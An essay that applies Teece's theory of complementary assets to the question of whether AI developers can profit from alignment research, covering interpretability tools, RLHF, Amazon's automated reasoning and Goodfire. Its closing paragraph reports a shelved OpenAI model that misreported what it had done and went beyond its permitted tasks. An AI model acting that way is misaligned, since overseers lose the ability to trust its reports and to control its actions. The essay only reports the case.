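In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper argues that language models keep a small set of concepts available for many kinds of reasoning, much as the brain does according to global workspace theory. The researchers found these concepts with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change in the model's activity at one layer would change its activity near the output, and averages this over many texts to get a matrix J. The researchers then multiply the layer's activity by J and turn the result into words the same way the model does for its output. This gives a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to produce later.

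Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. When Claude is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

Anthropic released code with the paper, along with a demonstration on open models. It had also sent Nanda an advance draft, so his team could report its replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B the same day, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The core claims held up, although some effects were weaker. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda couldn't tell whether his team had made mistakes or the model was less capable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* later reproduced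 a small example on an open model.

Anthropic's lead also includes the time before publication. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists, were discussing the findings with the company at the end of May, so it had at least five weeks in which few outsiders knew about the findings. It may have had much longer, because one of its examples comes from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, though the researchers may have gone back to that audit later.

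### Why these gaps are shorter than the Yale estimates

In most of the industries in the Yale survey, managers thought copying a major unpatented process would take one to three years. The median estimate was less than six months in only two of the 129 industries. Every gap in the interpretability table is three months or less.

The comparison exaggerates how exposed AI developers are to copying. The Yale managers estimated how long a rival would need to copy an innovation well enough to affect the market. Nanda's replications showed that a method worked on models anyone could download, which is an easier task. In July he said he would like to build the lens for auditing Google's Gemini models, so even the quickest replicator had more work to do before his employer could use it on a commercial product. The Yale managers were also considering processes whose owners had strong reasons to withhold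 the details. Anthropic, by contrast, published its methods and included an appendix of advice on training sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic gave up lead time by publishing its work, but it got useful research in return. Nanda noticed that the features in his 2023 autoencoder that almost never activated nearly all detected the same pattern. Anthropic followed this up in its research notes because such features were wasting most of the capacity of its widest autoencoders. While replicating the Jacobian lens, Nanda's team found that Qwen seemed to use Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" when it read ambiguous sentences. A developer that publishes gets this kind of research for free. Levin and colleagues thought something similar had happened in semiconductors in the 1950s and 1960s, when firms built on one another's work so quickly that strong protection might have held the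 whole industry back.

### What a lead in sparse autoencoders would have been worth

Researchers are less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders than they were in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that a feature can be useful without showing how the model works. Simpler methods sometimes do better. In one test, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adjusting the model's activity directly, using the average difference between languages, scored 84.5, while adjusting it through autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. More worryingly, trained models scored about the same as models with random weights on some measures of how interpretable their features are.

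Sparse autoencoders are still good for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In his commentary, Nanda calls both autoencoders and the Jacobian lens useful but flawed. He expects autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the lens does, but also more noise. The lens takes fewer resources to make, however, and in Anthropic's tests it helped an automated auditor somewhat more than autoencoders did.

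A developer that had kept sparse autoencoders to itself since 2023 would have had a long lead in using a mediocre tool. It would also have missed most of the outside work that exposed the tool's weaknesses, and might have trusted the tool for too long.

### Copying without a paper

Developers keep most of their training methods secret, so outsiders usually can't measure how long rivals take to copy an alignment method. The nearest substitute is how long rivals take to match a new model.

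In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag was longer for cyber capabilities, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Leads used to be longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI's first reasoning model had a much shorter lead. Although OpenAI hid the model's chains of thought, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the first really capable open reasoning model four months later. DeepSeek hadn't fully caught up, but it already knew that training a model to reason at length could work, and whether an approach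 can work is often the most expensive thing to find out.

These figures are an imperfect guide to interpretability. Distillation speeds up the copying of capabilities but not of a secret interpretability method, which might therefore stay exclusive for longer. But a leading developer's closest competitors usually have closed models and are less than four months behind. They also employ people who know the field well enough to have the same idea.

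Four months to a year seems a reasonable guess for the lead from an unpublished interpretability method that several developers are looking for. That is well short of the Yale range. In the earlier example, the developer would earn $13 million in four months or $40 million in a year, so the $20 million method could end in a loss or a good profit. If the developer published immediately, it would probably lose money unless many customers stayed. The lead from a method that nobody else is looking for could last longer, as it did for four years with GCHQ's encryption method, but such methods usually have fewer uses.

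### Does practice build an advantage?

Economists often describe the learning curve with the formula

cₙ = c₁n⁻ᵇ

where c₁ is the cost of doing something for the first time and cₙ is the cost of the nth time. With b ≈ 0.32, the cost falls by 20% each time experience doubles.

Suppose a developer's first safety audit of a new model takes 1,000 hours, and the time needed falls by 20% with each doubling of the number of audits it has done. Its second audit would take 800 hours, its fourth 640 and its eighth 512. A newcomer would still need 1,000 hours for its first, even if it had read every paper. But the advantage shrinks if both companies keep doing audits at the same rate. The newcomer's 56th audit would take about 274 hours, while the older developer's 64th would take about 262. An early start mainly helps while everyone is inexperienced, or if the leader keeps doing more audits than its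 rivals.

Nobody has published a learning curve for alignment audits, so these numbers are only an illustration. There is better evidence that the papers left out some of the skill. Nanda's first few autoencoders failed because he set the penalty on active features too high, which left almost every feature dead. Anthropic's researchers advised him not to train on too many words from the same text at once. Even in his successful autoencoder, about 60% of the features almost never activated, compared with 7% in Anthropic's main example. He suspected this was partly because he used a simpler method of reviving inactive features.

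Part of the difficulty is judging whether an autoencoder is any good. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a simple measure and found nothing satisfactory. A small change in settings can matter a great deal. In one experiment covered by Lamsiyah and colleagues, researchers used artificial data so they knew which features the autoencoder should find. It recovered 98.4% of those features when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. With a real language model, researchers don't know the correct features in advance, so they depend more on experience.

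However, this kind of skill spread quickly. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (February 2024) describes training autoencoders faster thanks to advice from Anthropic and others, including a trick for reviving dead features. The project came out of a mentoring programme where Nanda was a supervisor. Anthropic willingly shared know-how that had taken it months to develop, and outsiders learned it through a few conversations.

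Auditing experience is probably harder to pass on. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to suggest many false leads, and he would like more data on how often this happens. A developer that has used the lens on a dozen unreleased models will have some of that data. Its auditors will know, for example, that "fake" often appears when a model reads a contrived test, and they will waste less time on it. Outsiders can practise on open models but not on unreleased commercial ones, where the developer's experience is most relevant.

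New methods also make old skills less valuable. A researcher who spent 2024 learning to revive dead features doesn't need that skill to build a Jacobian lens, which has no features to revive. Knowing how to form and test a hypothesis about a model stays useful longer, so the learning curve probably gives a developer a longer lead in auditing than in training any particular tool.

### When AI does the copying

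Nanda's team gave a coding agent the Jacobian lens paper and reported that it replicated the method "pretty well", although its work needed checking. The replication also took little computing. Most of it is backward passes, which calculate how a change inside the model would affect its output. The number of passes is the number of texts multiplied by the width of the model's layers. Anthropic used 1,000 texts, which would require 5 million passes for a model 5,000 units wide. But its tests showed that 10 texts worked almost as well, and those would require only 50,000 passes.

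The team also tried the lens on a model with 397 billion parameters, using four texts. This took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, which would cost about $24 if each rents for $3 an hour. In the Yale survey, by contrast, respondents in only 8 of 127 industries thought a rival could copy even a typical unpatented process for less than a quarter of the original research cost.

Faster copying doesn't necessarily make research unprofitable, because AI can speed up discovery as well. Suppose a developer finds one method a year, and each method earns $40 million a year until rivals copy it after 12 months. If AI cuts the time for both discovery and copying to three months, the developer finds four methods a year and earns $10 million from each. Its income is the same, but each method now has to cost less than $10 million to make a profit. If AI speeds up only copying, the developer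 still finds one method a year, and its income falls by three-quarters.

So far, AI has probably helped people copy interpretability methods more than invent them, because a paper describes what to build and often how to test it, while finding a method worth building is a less well-defined task. Anthropic is trying to give that task to AI as well, with the automated alignment researchers it described in August 2026. If they succeed, its lead will come from having a system that keeps producing new methods, which a rival would still lack even if it could copy each published method within days.

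The same is true of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, which came from a model it had not released. Any competitor can use the theorems but can't produce the next few hundred until it has a comparable model. If open-weight models are any guide, that might take about four months, and a close rival could need less.

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with machine-checked proofs, which suggests that a developer's lead in formal verification could erode faster than a lead in interpretability. A computer can reject bad proofs automatically, so a rival can run many AI agents at once and keep whatever passes. The years of work that went into the CompCert compiler would then protect it much less from imitators, though writing a good specification would still be difficult. Interpretability results are hard to check, as the failed poetry and arithmetic experiments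 showed.

### Agent foundations and the race to be first

A head start earns nothing if it ends before anyone has a use for the result. Logical induction was published in 2016, and even if a rival had needed three years to master it, the lead would have ended in 2019 without earning anything.

A developer could try to keep such a theorem secret until it became useful, but the payoff would be small. If the two-year lead worth $73 million starts in 20 years, it is worth about $11 million today at a discount rate of 10%. If the theorem has only a 5% chance of ever being useful, that falls to roughly half a million dollars, and the chance that someone else discovers it in the meantime lowers the value further. AI mathematicians would make rediscovery more likely, though they might also bring the first practical use closer.

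The calculation changes if the first developer of very capable AI takes most of the market. Suppose that position is worth $1 trillion in 20 years, and exclusive knowledge of a theory raises a developer's chance of getting it by a tenth of a percentage point. That makes the theory worth $1 billion in 20 years, or about $150 million today. A developer that believed these numbers could justify a large agent foundations team on commercial grounds alone.

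It is uncertain whether the market will work this way. In a 2023 fundraising document reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. The four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 doesn't suggest a lead that large, although the prediction was about the years after 2026. Customers can still choose among several strong developers, and GPT-4's lead of more than a year has not become the norm.

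The best argument on the other side is that AI research could make a constant lead more valuable. If capability, on some measure, doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead has a model twice as capable as its rival's. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its model 16 times as capable. Customers might then have much less reason to buy from rivals. The leader could also use its better model to improve the next one, and so extend its lead. But this depends on research continuing to speed up, and a shortage of computing power or slow experiments could hold it back.

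Even in a market like that, the theory would have to give one developer an advantage over the others. A published theorem helps every competitor equally, so it doesn't change who finishes first. Agent foundations is also mainly about making AI safe to rely on, which helps a developer win only if safety is holding it back. For example, a developer might be unable to release its strongest model until it understands how the model will behave. That developer would have a strong commercial reason to keep the theory to itself while its rivals tried to finish similar models without it.

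## Complementary assets

A head start in interpretability is useless without a model to interpret. The economist David Teece built a general theory on this kind of dependence in 1986. It explains how a firm can profit from an idea that all its rivals can read about, and why the inventor may profit less than someone else.

### Teece's argument

Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, asks why pioneers so often lose their markets. Royal Crown introduced the first diet cola, for example, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately and wiped out its advantage. Teece's explanation has four steps:

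1. Know-how earns money only when someone sells or uses it, and this nearly always takes other assets, such as factories, sales staff or repair services.
2. If the idea is hard to copy, the inventor has time to build, buy or rent those assets.
3. If the idea is easy to copy, several firms soon have it, so having it is no longer an advantage. Success then depends on access to the other assets.
4. If those assets are scarce, their owners can take most of the profit. A firm with a monopoly over them could conceivably take all of it.

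"Profiting from Technological Innovation" (Teece, 1986) gives the formula for Coca-Cola as an example of knowledge that is easy to protect. Its example of knowledge that is almost impossible to protect is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. Published alignment theory is much more like the algorithm.

Teece divided complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the innovation:

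- Generic assets need no tailoring. A maker of running shoes can use mostly ordinary machinery.
- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction. For example, an innovation may need a particular sales network that would do perfectly well without it.
- Cospecialised assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair shops, and the shops needed cars with rotary engines.

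An inventor can safely rent generic assets because many suppliers offer them. Renting the other kinds is riskier because the owner may demand a large share of the profit or copy the idea.

The British company EMI lacked the complementary assets to keep its lead in CT scanners, which combine many X-ray measurements into a picture of a slice through the body. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the scanner, and the company introduced it in the United States in 1973. It was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing, which EMI wasn't equipped to provide. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric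 soon overtook. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

EMI kept collecting royalties. New American controls on hospital spending shrank the market in 1977, just as General Electric was gaining market share, so the lack of a service network probably wasn't EMI's only problem. Teece thought EMI could have avoided much of the trouble by partnering with a company like Siemens.

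Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2016), in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, summarise who gets most of the value in each situation:

| | Generic assets | Specialised assets |
|---|---|---|
| Idea easy to copy | Customers | Owners of the assets |
| Idea hard to copy | Innovator | Innovator and asset owners share it |

Their example for the top right cell is TiVo, which launched a digital video recorder in 1999. Cable and satellite companies already had the subscribers and could get similar boxes from other suppliers, so they took most of the profit.

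Teece's original paper was about single products. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) extended the theory to enabling technologies, which many industries can use and build on. Teece thought their pioneers usually keep only a tiny fraction of the value. *Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) explains that the inventor would need complementary assets in every market where the technology is useful. Echelon, for example, developed a networking standard for automation in factories, homes and vehicles. Tens of millions of devices use it, but Echelon sold for only $45 million in 2018. When Gambardella and colleagues checked the theory against a survey of European inventors, narrow technologies followed Teece's pattern, but the results for enabling ones were more mixed.

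### Which assets alignment theory needs

Five assets can help turn a theoretical safety result into revenue.

| Asset | What it adds | How scarce it is |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model weights | A valuable system to inspect, improve and sell | Very scarce for the newest models, though open-weight models are only months behind |
| Computing power | The means to train models and interpretability tools | Easy to rent in small amounts, scarce at the scale of a frontier model |
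| Preference data | Evidence of which answers people want | Less scarce than in 2022, because AI systems can now supply some of the ratings |
| Deployment logs | Records of how models fail in real use | Scarce, because only companies with many users have them |
| Cloud distribution | Access to businesses that already buy computing | Scarce, because three companies have most of the market |

Conversation logs are most useful for studying rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a developer with 100 million conversations should have about 100 examples. An outside researcher who tries 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Researchers can improve their odds by choosing prompts likely to cause failures, but they have to guess which prompts those are. The developer still has to recognise the failures in its logs, and privacy rules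 may limit what it can read.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) applied Teece's theory to generative AI as a whole in *Old Moats for New Models*. They expected that patents and secrecy would not keep innovative newcomers out for long, but that control over complementary assets would leave the market with a few large firms. The six complementary assets they list include safety and governance procedures. For a developer, then, alignment work is itself a complement to the model, because a customer who worries about insecure code may not buy the model without it.

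The newsletter Forward Future argues that models are hard to protect and easy to learn from, so the lasting value is in proprietary data and customer relationships. The four-month lag of open-weight models supports this, but the lag matters less for interpretability than it seems. A researcher who develops a method on an open model still can't sell an improvement to Claude or GPT without the consent of the company that has the weights.

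### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the clearest commercial record of any alignment method, though it falls outside the three bodies of theory this analysis covers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted AI systems to learn goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

To apply the method to a language model, a developer asks people to compare two answers to the same prompt. It then trains a reward model, r, to predict their choices by minimising

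−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where x is the prompt, y₊ is the answer people preferred, y₋ is the other answer, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores one answer two points above the other, it predicts an 88% chance that a person will prefer it. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

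In 2022 OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model needs less than a hundredth of the computation to generate each word. However, the raters were judging how well the models followed instructions, and the smaller model stored less information than the larger one.

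The InstructGPT paper also shows how much the method depended on assets OpenAI already had. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, while training GPT-3 had taken 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.) For a company that already had GPT-3, the method therefore added less than 2% to the computing required. A company without such a model had to train one first. OpenAI also had paying customers, who supplied most of the training prompts, and about 40 contractors who wrote and rated answers.

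The method of training assistants with human feedback was public before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had described its own assistant trained this way in April and published some of the comparisons, and DeepMind had described another in September. Neither had released its assistant to the public when ChatGPT launched. Azoulay and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and 100 million weekly users by that November. OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023, which earned it money from a product that used the method without its having to charge anyone for the method itself.

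Teece's theory only partly explains this. Google had far more users than OpenAI in 2022, as well as strong language models and DeepMind's expertise in human feedback, so it should have profited first if owning the assets were enough. OpenAI was willing to launch when others held back, and the launch gave it the customers and logs it had lacked. Microsoft also profited from owning a scarce asset, because OpenAI rented computing power from it and gave it a share of revenue.

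### Automated reasoning at Amazon

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, makes commercial use of ideas from formal verification. Its customers write policies that control who can read or change their data, and these policies are easy to get wrong. Suppose a hospital wants only its staff to read patient records, but an engineer writes a policy that blocks one former contractor and lets everyone else in. Testing the policy with the contractor's account would not reveal the mistake, because that account is correctly blocked.

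Amazon's tool Zelkova translates the policy into logic. Let P(r) mean that the policy allows request r, and S(r) that the hospital's rule allows it. The tool then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for a request such that

P(r) ∧ ¬S(r)

which means that the policy allows the request and the rule doesn't. In the hospital's case, the solver would find a request from a stranger. If it proves that no such request exists, the policy never allows more than the rule does. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because there are far too many possible requests to try. By 2022, Amazon was running about a billion solver queries a day.

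Amazon has since extended the approach to language models. It previewed Automated Reasoning checks in December 2024 and released them generally in August 2025, as part of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. A customer uploads a document, such as an airline's refund rules, and Amazon's software turns it into logical statements that the customer can review. One of them might be

refund ↔ (h ≤ 24 ∧ d ≥ 7)

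where h is the number of hours since the purchase and d is the number of days until the flight. If a chatbot tells someone who is flying in three days that they can have a refund, the solver detects the contradiction.

Amazon claims up to 99% verification accuracy. The logic is exact, but a language model translates the rules and the chatbot's answers into it and can make mistakes. The checks also cover only one answer at a time, whereas guaranteed safe AI would aim to prove that the chatbot itself is safe.

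Much of the theory behind these products came from outside Amazon. The solvers it has used include Z3, which Microsoft, its main competitor in cloud computing, developed and gives away. In 2023 Amazon also hired Leonardo de Moura, one of Z3's creators. Amazon contributed the translation of its own policy language, improvements to the solvers, and the engineering that makes them fast enough for everyday use. Above all, it had customers who already kept their data in its cloud, so it could add features to a service they were paying for, whereas CompCert's developers had to find buyers through a software company.

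Amazon doesn't publish what it earns from automated reasoning. It gives some checks away, presumably because they make its cloud more attractive, and charges for others, including those on model outputs. A cloud provider can also sell checks on models it didn't develop. This fits a recent revision of Teece's theory. In work summarised in Berkeley Policy Institute's *New article on MNEs, digital platforms, business ecosystems, and AI* (2026), Teece and Christos Pitelis argue that control increasingly comes from technical architecture, data flows and a firm's position among its partners, rather than from ownership alone.

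### Goodfire

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, doesn't own a frontier model, so Teece's theory predicts that it will struggle to keep the value of its work. Investors have nonetheless put $207 million into the company over three rounds. Goodfire raised $7 million in 2024 to develop tools for understanding and editing models. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports a $50 million round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

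Goodfire's main product in 2025 was Ember, a platform meant to work with any model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation and early partner, used Goodfire's tools to find biological concepts in Evo 2, the institute's model of DNA. Goodfire also works with Radical AI, which develops new materials, and has released free sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's open Llama models. Goodfire doesn't need a frontier developer's permission to work with partners that have their own models, or with open models that anyone can download.

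Goodfire needs permission to study the most valuable commercial models. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. Depending on the task, the four organisations may see model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

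Critics thought the access was too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

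The published terms for Apollo are more detailed than those for Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Other developers also control disclosure. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

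These terms make model access a bottleneck, Teece's word for a scarce asset that everyone else needs. If the agreement ended, OpenAI would still have its models and could ask its own interpretability team to continue the work. Goodfire would lose access to the models and to any tools it had fitted to them and couldn't take with it. Goodfire therefore depends more on OpenAI than OpenAI does on Goodfire, which gives OpenAI the stronger bargaining position.

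But OpenAI seems to have wanted more than temporary help. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays more of that report in Chinese, no sale followed because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers.

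If the report is right, an offer of that size counts against the simplest version of Teece's theory, because it suggests Goodfire had something that OpenAI couldn't quickly reproduce despite its models and computing power. Part of that advantage may have been Goodfire's staff. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

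Independence may also be a complementary asset. A developer would not let a competitor's interpretability team inspect its unreleased models, but it might give access to a supplier that works for all developers. Goodfire could then learn from more models than any single developer can, if its contracts let it reuse the findings. Anthropic's investment could make OpenAI more cautious about giving Goodfire access, though the $1 million was only 2% of the 2025 round. The valuation and the reported offer are evidence only of what people expect Goodfire to earn, so until it reports substantial profits, it is a promising exception to Teece's theory rather than a refutation.

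### Profiting from other people's theory

A developer with a frontier model can profit from alignment theory without paying for it. One example grew out of the work on human feedback. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford studied the best possible language model, π, for a given reward and a given penalty on drifting from the original model, π₀. They used a known result that the reward has to satisfy

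r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + c(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and c(x) depends only on the prompt. When a developer compares two answers to the same prompt, c(x) cancels out. The developer can therefore put this expression into the training objective for the reward model and train the language model on people's choices directly. It no longer needs a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

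A Stanford team published direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on preference data, in 2023. Meta used it to train Llama 3, released the following year. Meta already had the model, the computing power and the preference data, so it could apply the theory immediately. The researchers gained citations and reputation, but no share of whatever Llama was worth to Meta.

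This possibility changes how much a developer should be willing to pay for research. Suppose a result would be worth G to the developer and cost C to produce, and there is a probability q that somebody else will publish it in time anyway. Paying for the research is profitable only if

(1 − q)G > C

because the developer would often have got the benefit for free. If G is $30 million and C is $10 million, the research is a good investment when nobody else is working on the problem. If there is an 80% chance that a university or competitor will publish the result, paying for it adds only $6 million of expected value, so the developer should wait. If every developer reasons this way about the others, the result may never appear.

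Owning a large model also gives a developer a reason to fund research itself. Winter points out that a firm gets more from an idea when it can apply it across a lot of existing capacity, whether or not the law protects it. A developer with a billion users therefore has a larger G than one with a million. Complementary assets make developers more willing to fund useful work that nobody else will do, and less willing to fund work that others are likely to publish, as others did with sparse autoencoders.

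A developer that waits for others to publish research also risks being unable to use it. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms do research partly to understand and use other people's. This gives a developer good reason to employ an interpretability team, which would know which published methods are worth trying, but much less reason to pay an outside institute for theory that the institute will publish anyway.

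An institute could try to profit by buying assets that its discovery will make more valuable. Teece mentions Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and used up his profits in lawsuits against people who copied it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could have bought cotton-growing land before its price rose. But an alignment institute usually has too little capital to gain much this way. Suppose it owns $10 million of shares in a $1 trillion developer, and its theorem raises the developer's value by 1%. Shareholders gain $10 billion, of which the institute gets $100,000.

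### Theory fitted to one's own models

Alignment theory may be worth more to a developer when it fits that developer's own system, which would limit how freely it moves between companies. Developers would then have a reason to pay for research that outsiders couldn't replace and competitors couldn't use.

Amazon is the best example supporting this reply. Zelkova's translation captures the precise meaning of Amazon's access policies. Microsoft could use the same solver, but it would have to write a different translation for its own cloud. Amazon controls the policy language and can keep it stable for years, so the translation stays useful. The translation and the cloud service are close to cospecialised, since each is more valuable with the other.

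Interpretability supports the reply less well. A sparse autoencoder or Jacobian lens matrix fitted to one model won't work on a model with different weights. But a competitor needs only the method, which it can apply to its own model. Nearly all large language models use some form of the transformer, so methods usually transfer between companies with modest changes. The fitted tools also lose much of their value when the developer replaces the model and has to fit new ones.

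A developer could instead design its models around a theory. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with the softmax linear unit, which changed how strongly neurons respond to their inputs. In a blinded test, the share of neurons that researchers found easy to interpret rose from 35% to 60%, with little effect on performance. But the researchers suspected that the change made some features easier to see while hiding others. Anthropic's later work concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which don't require a special architecture. Anthropic had also published the design of the softmax linear unit, so any developer could adopt it.

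Theory fitted to a particular system is worth more to that system's developer than to competitors when the system is stable and unusual. Access rules and other software with a written specification fit this description better than language models do. A general method is worth about as much to a competitor with a similar model as to the developer that paid for it.

### What would complement a theorem in agent foundations?

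Abstract mathematics can be profitable for companies that own a complementary asset. George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm in 1947 while working for the US Air Force. Within a few years, oil companies were using this kind of mathematics to find the most profitable way to blend gasoline. Anyone could read about the method, but only a company with a refinery could make money by blending gasoline better.

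Nobody has yet built the complementary asset that would turn logical induction into a product. A frontier model's weights don't help much, because the theorem provides no method for interpreting or training them. The algorithm is too slow to be practical with any realistic amount of computing power. Preference data and deployment logs are about the behaviour of existing models, not the idealised reasoner in the theorem. A cloud provider could distribute software based on logical induction, but no useful software of this kind exists.

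The scarcest asset at present is probably the small group of people who can extend the theory. They can leave an employer whenever they like, but without a product there is no profit for them to bargain over. AI systems that are good at mathematics might substitute for some of them. A developer could use such a system to look for a fast approximation to logical induction, then test the results on its own models.

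Teece later called this technological complementarity, in which an innovation has little value until someone creates or redesigns another technology. The laser, for example, had no obvious application when it was invented around 1960. Agent foundations may likewise have little value until developers build AI systems whose goals and reasoning they can specify explicitly enough for the theorems to apply. A company that builds such a system can use the published theorems without paying the people who proved them.

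## Safety benefits that fall on outsiders

Owning a frontier model doesn't help a developer charge the outsiders whom a safety result protects. When the result would benefit them greatly but has little commercial value, a developer can reasonably turn down the research even though its benefit to society would far exceed its cost.

Let P be the commercial value of a result, and a the share of it that goes to the developer that paid for the research. L is the loss that each developer avoids by using the result, such as a cancelled launch. H is the harm that outsiders avoid, and s is the share of H that comes back to the developer through prices, liability or regulation. The developer's return is

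R = aP + L + sH

If n developers use the result, society's return is

W = P + nL + H

Patents, secrecy, lead time and complementary assets all work by raising a. They do nothing for s.

### Two results that protect outsiders equally

Suppose two pieces of research cost $30 million each, and each would prevent $900 million of harm to outsiders. Four developers could use the results, and the developer that pays for the research receives 1% of the outsiders' benefit. All numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented, and the table's amounts are in millions of dollars.

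| | Interpretability result | Agent foundations result |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value, P | 100 | 5 |
| Share kept, a | 40% | 20% |
| Each developer's avoided loss, L | 10 | 2 |
| Developer's return, R | 40 + 10 + 9 = 59 | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| Society's return, W | 100 + 40 + 900 = 1,040 | 5 + 8 + 900 = 913 |

A developer would fund the interpretability result and make a profit of 29. It would turn down the agent foundations result because it would lose 18, even though that result would cost 30 and be worth 913 to society.

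Stronger ownership wouldn't change that decision. If the developer kept all the commercial value, its return on the agent foundations result would rise only from 12 to 16. If s rose from 1% to 5%, the return would be 48. The developer breaks even when s is 3%.

Ownership can also reduce society's total return. Suppose the developer keeps the interpretability method secret, which doubles its share of the commercial value to 80%. If each of the four developers' models causes a quarter of the harm, outsiders avoid only 225 in harm, because the other three developers' models cause as much as before. The developer's return rises from 59 to about 92, while society's falls from 1,040 to 335.

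So far the example assumes that research works and pays off immediately. Suppose instead that the agent foundations research has a 25% chance of success and takes ten years to pay off. At a discount rate of 10% a year, each dollar of return is worth less than ten cents today. The developer's return falls from 12 to 1.2, and even with s at 5% it falls from 48 to 4.6. Society's return falls from 913 to 88, which is still almost three times the cost. The developer would now need to capture about 34% of the outsiders' benefit to break even. The interpretability result loses less of its value. With a 60% chance of success and a one-year wait, it is worth 32 to the developer, which is still barely profitable.

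Raising s also doesn't stop a developer from waiting for others to publish, because the developer gets its share of H no matter who paid for the research. If there is a 50% chance that someone else will publish the agent foundations result in time, paying for the work adds only half of the 48, or 24, to the developer's expected benefit. That is less than the cost of 30, even assuming no delay or risk of failure.

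### What an alignment failure costs the developer

Developers seldom publish what a safety problem has cost them, so L is hard to estimate. A rare public example came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back.

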